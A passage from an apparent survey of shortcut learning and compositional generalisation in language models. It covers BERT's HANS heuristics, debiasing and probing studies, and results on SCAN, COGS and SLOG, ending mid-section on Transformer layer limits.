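For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for pairs where it gives the right answer and five for pairs where it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the thirty templates. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis simply for being implausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the test needed. They counted both contradiction and neutral as "non-entailment" because the two were hard to tell apart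 for many pairs.

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics work, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where the heuristics fail, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent, when chance was 50%. Three older models without BERT's pretraining did even worse on most of these, although one of them received a parse tree of each sentence as input. A model that was only guessing on unfamiliar sentences would have scored nearer to chance. BERT misjudged every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

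Some people find the sentences hard. The 95 online participants who passed the attention checks scored 76%, while three linguists scored 97%. But the participants did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so the heuristics can't explain most of their mistakes.

BERT had very likely learned enough grammar to do better, since it does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think the main problem was that training on MNLI did little to make it use that grammar. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support the overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it.

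Even so, the 261 counterexamples are about 11% of these pairs. In the experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, models pretrained on a billion words stopped using a surface rule when less than 1% of the training data contradicted it. Counterexamples may have less effect in natural data because a second shortcut can account for them. In 133 of the 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these 133 pairs by keeping the overlap heuristic and adding an exception for negation.

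### How much depends on the random seed

The scores above come from a single fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained BERT and the same MNLI data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT, which both depend on the random seed.

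On new MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading, they scored between 5% and 55%, averaging 28%. On pairs that swap subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the MNLI scores. Models trained from scratch also vary with the random seed.

How far BERT relied on overlap varied widely by chance between runs, but no run avoided all three heuristics. None scored above 14% on the misleading subsequence pairs or above 24% on the misleading constituent pairs.

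McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different parameter settings do equally well on MNLI, so small accidents decide which one training reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the runs that generalised and the runs that used the overlap heuristic lie in separate basins (regions of parameter values where the loss is low), with higher loss in between. This makes it unlikely that the weaker runs would have reached the better solution with more training.

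### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to add training pairs that contradict the heuristics. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have achieved that result just by memorising thirty templates. To check, the researchers repeated the training several times, leaving out six templates each time and testing on those six. Some of the improvement carried over to the omitted templates. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, although its training included no such pairs. On pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", it rose from 8% to 84%.

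The counterexamples removed one shortcut but created others, which made BERT worse in some cases. It had always accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". When the researchers left out this template but kept the one for passive sentences with non-entailed hypotheses, BERT's accuracy on such pairs fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Accuracy also fell from 100% to 3% on pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran".

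The extra training also transferred unevenly to a different set of sentences, comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long, possibly because HANS sentences are mostly short.

### Training against a biased model

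Writing counterexamples for every possible shortcut takes a lot of work. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tried to make better use of existing data. They first trained a deliberately biased model, a linear classifier whose only inputs are measures of word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. They then used its predictions when training the main model.

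One way to do this is down-weighting. If the biased model assigns probability b to a pair's correct label, that pair gets a weight of 1 − b when the main model is trained. Pairs that can be solved from overlap alone then have little effect on training. This works only if the biased model gets enough pairs wrong. In a test with an artificial cue that ruled out one label but didn't settle which of the other two was right, nearly all the pairs got the same weight and the method barely helped.

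The other way is a product of experts, which combines the two models' predictions during training:

p̂<sub>i</sub> = softmax(log p<sub>i</sub> + log b<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities that the main model and the biased model give to each label for pair *i*. The formula multiplies them label by label and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model to make the combined prediction p̂<sub>i</sub> correct. At test time, the main model predicts the label without the biased model.

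Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the right label 0.9, the combined probability is 0.9 and the main model has little left to learn from that pair. If the biased model gives the right label only 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1, and the main model would have to give that label 0.9 to raise the combined probability to 0.5. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs on which overlap is misleading.

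Multiplying the probabilities makes sense if, once the label is known, the overlap features carry no information about the rest of the pair. This is often false. In another artificial test, a second marker showed when the cue was unreliable, and the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that the cue indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned about 33%. Clark and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying log b<sub>i</sub> by a learned factor, so that the main model could adjust the weight given to the biased model's prediction. This solved the artificial problem but helped BERT less on HANS than the plain product did.

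Both methods require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, removed this requirement by using a small BERT as the biased model, with 4 million parameters compared with the main model's 110 million. It scored 67% on MNLI and 0.4% on the non-entailed half of HANS, so it had learned the overlap heuristic without anyone specifying it. They also examined 1,000 training pairs that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with many words in common.

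The table compares the remedies on BERT. The HANS scores are averages over entailed and non-entailed pairs.

| Remedy | HANS, before and after | MNLI, before and after | Must the shortcut be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs | about 55% → 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% | Yes |
| Down-weighting with an overlap classifier | 62.4% → 69.2% | 84.2% → 83.5% | Yes |
| Product of experts with an overlap classifier | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.2% → 83.0% | Yes |
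| Product of experts with a small BERT | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.5% → 81.4% | No |
| The same, mixed with ordinary training | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.5% → 83.3% | No |

Adding counterexamples had the advantage of using the test's own templates. The other remedies raised scores by 5 to 7 points, which is less than the difference between untreated BERT's score in the HANS paper (about 55%) and in the other two papers (62.4%). Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, so the small advantage they found for down-weighting over the product of experts may be due to chance. Sanh and colleagues averaged six runs, which makes their gain more reliable.

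However, there was a trade-off that their averages don't show. With the product of experts, accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Part of the improvement came from the model answering "entailment" less often. When they used a larger biased model, with 41 million parameters, the main model learned something close to the opposite of the heuristic, scoring 97% on non-entailed pairs, 3% on entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI. A developer would need to test for the shortcut to notice this and choose a suitable size for the biased model, so the method still requires some knowledge of what might go wrong.

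The gain on HANS didn't clearly carry over to hypothesis-only clues, even though the small BERT had learned some of them. On MNLI's hard pairs, the untreated BERT scored 77.0%, the product of experts 76.5%, and the mixed version 77.6%. The method does work on other tasks if developers train a new pair of models for each one. In fact-checking, for example, it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% on a test designed to defeat shortcuts, but lowered it from 85.6% to 82.0% on the ordinary test.

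### More pretraining

Pretraining a model on more text doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is, but it takes far more computation than the other remedies. HANS provides indirect evidence that it helps. On misleading overlap pairs, BERT scored 16% and the three models without pretraining scored 1% or 2%, but BERT also had a different architecture, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen say they can't separate the two explanations. Warstadt and colleagues provide better evidence, because they varied the amount of pretraining and found that models with more of it needed fewer counterexamples to stop using a surface rule.

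This suggests that pretraining and counterexamples work best together. Pretraining can make the grammatical features available, but the fine-tuning data still needs counterexamples to get the model to use them. All 100 BERT runs had the same pretraining, and most still relied on word overlap.

### Where the heuristics appear inside BERT

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) looked for the point at which BERT picks up the heuristics. They fine-tuned the 24-layer version on 25 to 16,000 MNLI pairs, excluding neutral ones, then trained probes on its activations to tell entailed from non-entailed pairs. They treated better probe performance on MNLI than on HANS as a sign of the heuristics.

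Before fine-tuning, there was no such gap. A probe on layer 23 scored 59% on MNLI and 61% on HANS. The scores were still close after fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs (71% and 70%), but they had diverged after 8,000 (73% and 58%) and remained apart after 16,000 (86% and 72%). The gap opened mainly in the last five layers. When half of a 16,000-pair training set came from HANS, the gap disappeared, and both scores were about 83%.

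Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the heuristics come from fine-tuning, not pretraining. That is plausible, but scores of around 60% are too close to chance to show much about the pretrained model. They found the same pattern in DeBERTa, a related model that scored much higher (68% and 70%). This makes their conclusion more convincing. The drop to 58% on HANS and the later recovery are hard to explain, and could be another example of how much fine-tuning runs differ.

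They also found that after 16,000 pairs the model's own answers on HANS were still at chance, while the probe scored 72%. They take this to mean that BERT keeps relevant knowledge that it doesn't use. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, so it may instead have learned to recognise some of the thirty HANS templates. A second probe, which used no labels, stayed close to 50% on HANS, which supports this alternative. It searched the activations for a direction that separates a statement from its negation, so it had less opportunity to learn the templates.

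### Predicting when a remedy will help

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student-workshop paper, proposes a way to tell in advance whether a remedy is worth applying. It trains one probe for the task and another for the shortcut, and measures how closely their directions align:

|cos(w<sub>c</sub>, w<sub>s</sub>)| = |w<sub>c</sub> · w<sub>s</sub>| / (‖w<sub>c</sub>‖ ‖w<sub>s</sub>‖),

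where w<sub>c</sub> and w<sub>s</sub> are the weights of the two probes. A value near 0 means that the model keeps the two kinds of information apart, and a value near 1 means that they share a direction. The proposed remedy adds a penalty for alignment to the training loss.

Singh tested the penalty on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, using training data in which the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. When the shortcut was word overlap in MNLI, the penalty raised accuracy on balanced test pairs from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. It also helped when capital letters indicated the sentiment of a film review. It made no difference when the cue was a speaker's label at the start of the review, which Singh attributes to the low alignment in that case.

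The idea is sensible, because a model may encode a cue without using it. But the results need replication before anyone relies on them. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a strange coincidence in separate experiments, and the paper labels its plots of different seeds "illustrative". In its graphs, word overlap also has about the same alignment as the speaker's label, roughly 0.1, so alignment doesn't explain why the penalty helped in one case and not the other.

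### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Larger language models can do natural language inference from an instruction, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several of these models with Shortcut Suite, which combines HANS pairs with altered MNLI pairs. The table shows the models' accuracy on HANS with no worked examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the score for entailed pairs, then for non-entailed pairs.

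| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 94.0% / 100.0% | 98.0% / 61.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 76.9% / 40.0% | 72.8% / 46.4% | 60.6% / 25.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
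| Llama-3-70B | 94.3% / 96.8% | 99.7% / 39.9% | 83.9% / 11.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, step by step | 79.2% / 99.1% | 93.9% / 58.2% | 48.5% / 71.6% |

GPT-4 overcame the overlap heuristic and did much better than BERT on the subsequence and constituent heuristics. Llama-2-13B looked much like BERT, labelling nearly every subsequence and constituent pair as entailed. Scores on non-entailed pairs are misleading by themselves, though, because models differ in their default answers. Mistral-7B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on non-entailed subsequence pairs, but it tended to answer "neutral" even on ordinary MNLI pairs, and it got 42% of the entailed subsequence pairs wrong.

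Yuan and colleagues report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The Llama-2 results fit this pattern when the prompt includes three MNLI pairs as worked examples. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models then scored 59.5%, 12.4% and 3.1% on non-entailed subsequence pairs. Without examples, the results don't fit the pattern, because the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 13-billion one on these pairs. For GPT-3.5, replacing the MNLI examples with pairs from the shortcut tests raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 38.7% to 90.3%. The choice of examples in a prompt can therefore encourage or discourage a shortcut, much as fine-tuning data can.

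Asking a model to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4's score on non-entailed constituent pairs by 14 points but lowered its score on non-entailed subsequence pairs by 12. Llama-3-70B improved on non-entailed pairs of every kind, but its accuracy on entailed constituent pairs fell from 83.9% to 48.5%, so it partly traded one kind of error for another. Writing out the steps doesn't help if the model first misreads the sentence. In one published example, the premise was "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers". The model restated this as a belief that the managers had introduced the bankers, and so reached the wrong answer.

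GPT-4 did well on overlap but was still susceptible to other cues. When Yuan and colleagues added an obvious truth containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of MNLI hypotheses, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of the new errors may be reasonable answers, since a careful reader could call a hypothesis neutral if the premise never mentions colours. But GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often, which suggests that the negation words influenced it.

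These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. CenterBench provides partial evidence about models from 2025. In its tests on nested sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost stopped relying on plausibility when it wrote out its reasoning. A high HANS score would be harder to interpret for a current model than for BERT, because the test's sentences and answers have been public since 2019 and may be in the training data. New sentences written so that the same three heuristics fail would make a fairer test.

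## Translating sentences of unseen structure into commands and logical forms

A model that labels sentence pairs has only three answers to choose from, so it can often be right by luck or by shortcut. Guessing is much harder if the model has to write out the meaning of a whole sentence in a formal notation, as it does in the datasets SCAN, COGS and SLOG. Each test sentence in these datasets is a new combination of words and phrases that appear in the training data.

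Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 English words and translated into sequences of six actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. They then trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%, or 60.2% when they gave it the correct length of each answer. So it often stopped at the wrong point, but it also made other errors on longer outputs. Longer outputs also cause trouble in arithmetic and other computations.

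In the third SCAN test, "jump" appears only by itself in training, while other verbs appear in every kind of command. The network must then carry out commands such as "jump around left". People do this easily. Anyone who learns that "to dax" is a verb understands "dax twice". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks did very poorly on this test as well.

### From a sentence to its logical form

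Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used more varied English and a notation closer to the one linguists use for meaning. One of their training sentences is "Noah ate the cake on the plate". If we count the words from zero, "ate" is word 1, "cake" is word 3 and "plate" is word 6. The logical form names each event and object after the position of its word:

\*cake(x<sub>3</sub>); \*plate(x<sub>6</sub>); eat.agent(x<sub>1</sub>, Noah) AND eat.theme(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) AND cake.nmod.on(x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>6</sub>)

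The asterisks mark nouns that follow "the". The agent is whoever eats, the theme is what gets eaten, and "nmod.on" (for "noun modifier") means that the cake is on the plate.

In the training sentences, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects. In the test, they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned":

\*cake(x<sub>1</sub>); \*table(x<sub>4</sub>); cake.nmod.on(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>) AND burn.theme(x<sub>5</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>)

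A model that takes the nearest noun as the verb's subject would end with burn.theme(x<sub>5</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>), which means that the table burned.

The training data is ambiguous in the same way as the yes/no questions about walruses. It fits both a rule that any noun phrase can contain a prepositional phrase and a rule that only objects can. Kim and Linzen expect a learner to choose the general rule because children apparently do so without hearing modifiers in every position.

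### Known words in new roles, known phrases in new places

Eighteen of the 21 kinds of test sentence in COGS require lexical generalisation, which means interpreting a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The structure is familiar, so a model can use it as a template and insert the word. The other three kinds require structural generalisation. One has a modified subject, and the other two have clauses or prepositional phrases nested 3 to 12 deep, whereas those in training are nested at most two deep.

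Kim and Linzen's Transformer scored 96% on sentences like those in training but only 35% on new combinations. It got almost none of the structural items right, so its score on the lexical items must have been about 41%. A Transformer five times larger did no better. Giving the models 100 training examples of each rare word instead of one helped considerably, but this remedy applies only to the lexical items.

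Csordás and colleagues raised the overall score to 81% in 2021 with an ordinary Transformer, after adjusting the training settings and encoding the distance between words rather than only their absolute positions. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) separated the lexical and structural scores to see where such gains had come from. They compared several sequence-to-sequence models, which read one string and write another, with two parsers, LeAR and the AM-Parser, which predict a tree and use it to build the logical form. The sequence-to-sequence models included the pretrained Transformers BART and T5 and a specialised model by Zheng and Lapata.

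| Model | Lexical cases | Modified subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BART | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| T5 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Zheng and Lapata | 99% | 0% | 12% | 39% |
| LeAR | 99% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| AM-Parser | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% |

The improvement by Csordás and colleagues was entirely lexical. Another team's sequence-to-sequence model scored 100% on every test after training on extra data generated with a grammar. However, that data included deeply nested sentences, and the model still failed on sentences nested more deeply than those it had seen.

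### Errors that follow word order

A model might fail these tests because the notation is strange, so Yao and Koller tried a much easier output, a list of each word's part of speech. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 wrote eleven labels for nine words and labelled the third word, "on", as a verb. Its answer had the pattern of a training sentence, with a subject, a verb and then an object followed by prepositional phrases. T5 and BART both scored 0% on sentences with modified subjects, while giving each word its most common label scored 92%. This is good evidence of a surface heuristic, because the models followed a familiar sentence pattern even when it did not fit the input.

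BART's encoder, which reads the sentence, seems to keep the information needed to do better. Yao and Koller trained a probe on it, using some of the test constructions, and the probe recovered all the roles in 82% of sentences with modified subjects, compared with 25% for a probe on random vectors. But a probe trained only on COGS's original training data scored 0%, so it had the same difficulty as BART in learning the general rule from that data. Giving BART the correct syntax tree as input didn't help with modified subjects either.

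Changing the output format can also hide a model's failure to generalise to new structures. Yao and Koller turned COGS into questions such as "What was burned?", which the model had to answer with words from the sentence. T5 got 100% on modified subjects, but it could have done so by copying everything to the left of the verb. Yao and Koller then wrote harder questions about sentences like "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", where the tense of "slept" shows that Oliver slept. T5 scored 16% on combinations of tenses absent from training.

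*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) makes it easier to see which surface rules the models use. It extends COGS to 17 structural cases, adding relative clauses, questions and centre-embedding. T5 scored 40.6% overall and LLaMA, a larger language model from Meta, scored 40.1%, while the AM-Parser scored 70.8%. The next table compares different positions for the same kind of modified noun phrase.

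| Example | Transformer without pretraining | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

The Transformers do worst on the last two rows, where "mat" comes between a verb and a noun that belongs with it. In sentences like "A cat on the mat froze", they often said that the mat froze. A preference for the nearest noun doesn't explain the drop between the first two rows, because no unrelated noun intervenes in either. Li and colleagues found signs that the models also attach the prepositional phrase to the noun right after the verb. That rule works for every modified object in training, but in the second row it would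 wrongly put the fish on the mat.

### Depth and length

Deeper sentences are also longer, so COGS can't show whether depth or length causes the failures. Li and colleagues therefore trained models on sentences nested up to two deep and exactly four deep, then tested them at depths of three and five to twelve. A Transformer without pretraining got every centre-embedded sentence of depth three wrong, although it had trained on deeper ones, so length can't be the whole explanation.

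Output length still affects accuracy. When the correct logical form was longer than any in training, none of the Transformers got any deeply nested items right. When it was within the training range, LLaMA scored 46.0% on deeply nested prepositional phrases and 40.2% on nested clauses, but still 0% on centre-embedding. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports some progress on deep centre-embedding. Two versions of its extra training phase raised T5's accuracy by 8 and 14 points on a variant of SLOG with simpler notation.

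The AM-Parser handled deep nesting almost perfectly, but it scored 0% on questions like "What did Emma say that the cat found?" because the links between the words cross, and its trees don't allow that. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, fixed this with a grammar whose categories specify whether a word combines with material on its left or its right. A pretrained Transformer, DeBERTa, picks a category for each word, and a fixed procedure does the rest. The system reached 90.7% on SLOG, but Wei designed some of the categories for SLOG's relative clauses and questions. The score is evidence that a Transformer can supply the right categories to a grammar that generalises, but little evidence about whether it would work out such a grammar by itself.

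### How much of the failure comes from the tests

Critics have long argued that the datasets exaggerate the difficulty or misidentify its source. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In COGS, some of the difficulty comes from numbering variables by word position. Modifiers never appear near the start of a training sentence, so a model never sees a low-numbered variable such as x<sub>1</sub> with a modifier. In 2023, Wu and colleagues added filler words like "um" and moved some objects to the front of the sentence, which raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%. SLOG addresses the same problem by adding standalone phrases like "the cat on the table" to the training data, yet T5 still scored below 1% on modified subjects.

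Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) give the most substantial reply in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They point out that COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases with a prepositional phrase. A learner sees hundreds of nouns appear as both subjects and objects, which is good evidence that a new noun can do the same, but it has hardly any such evidence about new kinds of phrase.

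To test this, they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never put a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row of the table also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| COGS in a revised notation, with extra sentences | 1.7% |
| + "a dog eating a bone" as subject | 6.2% |
| + the same kind of phrase as object | 16.8% |
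| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, since the first row already has about as much text as the last. Variable numbering doesn't explain most of it either. Putting the "eating a bone" phrases in subjects gives the model examples of modifiers with low-numbered variables, but accuracy rose much more when the phrases appeared in objects as well. The model apparently needs examples of the same phrase in both roles. Such examples are indirect evidence about prepositional phrases, much like the evidence that some empiricists think children use to learn how to form questions.

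The final step to 92.4% is less impressive than it looks, because a good part of those last 19 points may come from the invented phrases' resemblance to prepositional phrases. The invented phrases have the form "the dog a2 a deck", with a made-up word between two nouns, and a prepositional phrase looks the same to a model that doesn't know English. Only the label in the logical form differs. Some results before this step also had standard deviations of up to 18 points across random seeds.

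Moisio and colleagues then made 120 versions of SCAN that varied the number of verbs, verb-phrase patterns and whole-command patterns. Models scored between 0% and 3% on a new item of each type when there was little variety, and between 60% and 90% when there was plenty, with structural generalisation no harder than lexical. On SLOG, the same approach combined with a simpler notation raised the average only from 27.7% to 47.7%, leaving out four of the 17 cases. Accuracy was about 35% on modified subjects and only 1.8% on subjects with relative clauses. Transformers can therefore generalise structurally, but limited variety in the training data doesn't explain all of their failures.

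Researchers also dispute whether the structural items are fair. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a fair training set should show each operation with every form of input used with it in the test. By that standard, COGS's structural items are unfair, and in 2025 Jabbar and colleagues argued that the modified-subject test is not even well-posed. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered. That seems a good reason to set the test, but it doesn't make the result a fair comparison with people, who know far more English than COGS contains.

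### Meta-learning

One can also train a model to learn from examples instead of changing the examples. Lake and Baroni tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard Transformer on many episodes, each of which assigned new meanings to the words. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. In each episode, the model received a few commands with their translations, then a new command to translate. Memorising the meaning of "jump" was useless, so the model had to work it out from the examples and apply it in a new combination.

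This model got more than 99% of the items right on SCAN's "jump" test and on COGS's lexical cases, but none right on SCAN's longer commands or COGS's three structural cases. The episodes explain the difference fairly well, since swapping the meanings of words gives a model practice with new words in familiar structures but not with new structures. An earlier meta-learning method by Conklin and colleagues had the same limitation, scoring 88% on the lexical cases and 0% on the structural ones in Yao and Koller's comparison.

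### Gaps in the training combinations

A model can also pass a test of new combinations of functions without combining the functions itself. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this with short sequences of functions applied to strings of letters. One function keeps only the vowels, another returns the most frequent letter, and a third sorts the letters. Suppose the training data includes "keep the vowels, find the most frequent letter, sort" and the test has "find the most frequent letter, sort, keep the vowels". Both sequences give the same output for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, such as "banana", which becomes "a". For those strings, a model that has learned the first sequence as a single operation can reuse it for the second.

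Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. They measure how far a test is open to this shortcut by

δ = (number of test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (number of test sequences).

Their second condition, module coverage, is about whether each function appears in the same places in training and in the test. If sorting always comes last in training, a model may learn to expect it there and fail when it comes first. A pair of functions that never appear next to each other in training leaves a similar gap. For sequences of k functions, they measure the gap in positions by

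D = (1/k) Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>f</sub> P<sub>test</sub>(f at j) log [P<sub>test</sub>(f at j) / P<sub>train</sub>(f at j)],

where P(f at j) is the share of sequences with function f in position j. D is 0 when training and test match, and it grows as they diverge.

Small Transformers trained to give only the final output had 4% accuracy when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 70% when all of them did. In a stricter experiment, each function replaced letters according to a random table, so different sequences almost never had the same overall effect. Accuracy was 0%, even for sequences of two functions. Models that also learned to write out each intermediate result did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same length, but too got worse as D increased. Equivalences made the decline steeper on the string functions, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning.

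The 4% figure depends on counting two sequences as equivalent if they agree on just 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required 95% agreement, the models scored 84% with supposedly no equivalents in training. They attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter definition misses. But a model that can use a sequence that agrees with the right one on only some inputs may be doing more than reusing a memorised operation. The experiment with random tables avoids this problem and is the better evidence.

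The absence of modified subjects from COGS's training set resembles a gap in module coverage, because the test sentences contain a familiar kind of phrase in a position it never occupied in training. Pruthi and colleagues leave open how far their results extend from sequences to nested structures, but they found a related effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it didn't.

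### Combining transformations at test time

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, asked when structural knowledge appears in training and whether a model can recombine it later. They used pairs of English sentences related by a grammatical change, such as a statement and its question. To see how strongly a model registers the change, they averaged its final-layer vectors for each sentence and measured the distance between the two averages:

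d = ‖h̄(A(s)) − h̄(s)‖,

where s is the original sentence, A(s) is the changed one and h̄ is the average vector. In Pythia-410M, a small language model with saved copies from throughout its training, this distance grew steadily and then rose sharply at around step 64,000. Different changes also produced distinct clusters of vectors.

A larger distance needn't mean better knowledge of structure, because it would also grow if all the model's vectors got longer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rise in distance tracks performance on complex reasoning tasks and not next-word prediction, but elsewhere they say that it fits next-word prediction better.

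They tested recombination more directly by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on combinations of transformations, such as A after B and B after C, and then asking for A after C. One combination makes "The artist applied the makeup" passive and then turns it into a question, "Was the makeup applied by the artist?" When the training examples omitted the intermediate sentence, the model's answers shared most of their words with the correct ones but rarely matched them exactly, even for combinations it had been trained on. It also did poorly on new combinations. Supplying the result of the first step helped. The training set had only about 500 examples of each combination, so the failure may partly reflect too little training on an unusual task.

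### Large models and exposure to the tests

None of these studies tests a leading model from 2025 or 2026. LLaMA's 40.1% on SLOG dates from 2023 and is weak evidence of what current models can do. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because these tests and their answers, like those of HANS, have been public for years.

Any large collection of English contains subjects like "the cake on the table", so even if pretraining data doesn't include the answers, it exposes models to the modified subjects that COGS deliberately leaves out of its training set. Jabbar and colleagues found that pretrained language models had no trouble with these subjects, which they attribute to prior exposure. Exposure doesn't guarantee success, though, since T5 and BART had surely seen such subjects too, and both scored 0% at translating them into logical forms.

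Li and colleagues suggest that deep centre-embedding is the safest test for pretrained models, because clauses nested more than three deep are very rare in ordinary text. LLaMA got none of the deeply centre-embedded sentences right. A test of a current model would also need new sentences and unfamiliar notation.

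## Computing with states, digits and trees in a fixed number of layers

A Transformer's fixed number of layers, as well as its training data, might explain why it fails on long or deeply nested inputs. The input passes through the layers only once before the model produces its next word, and many procedures seem to need more steps than there are layers. To find out whether a string of 100 bits has an odd number of ones, a person would go through it bit by bit, keeping track of whether the count so far is even or odd. That takes 100 steps, while a small Transformer might have only twelve layers.

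### Fewer layers than symbols

An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its state after symbol number *t* is

q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>),

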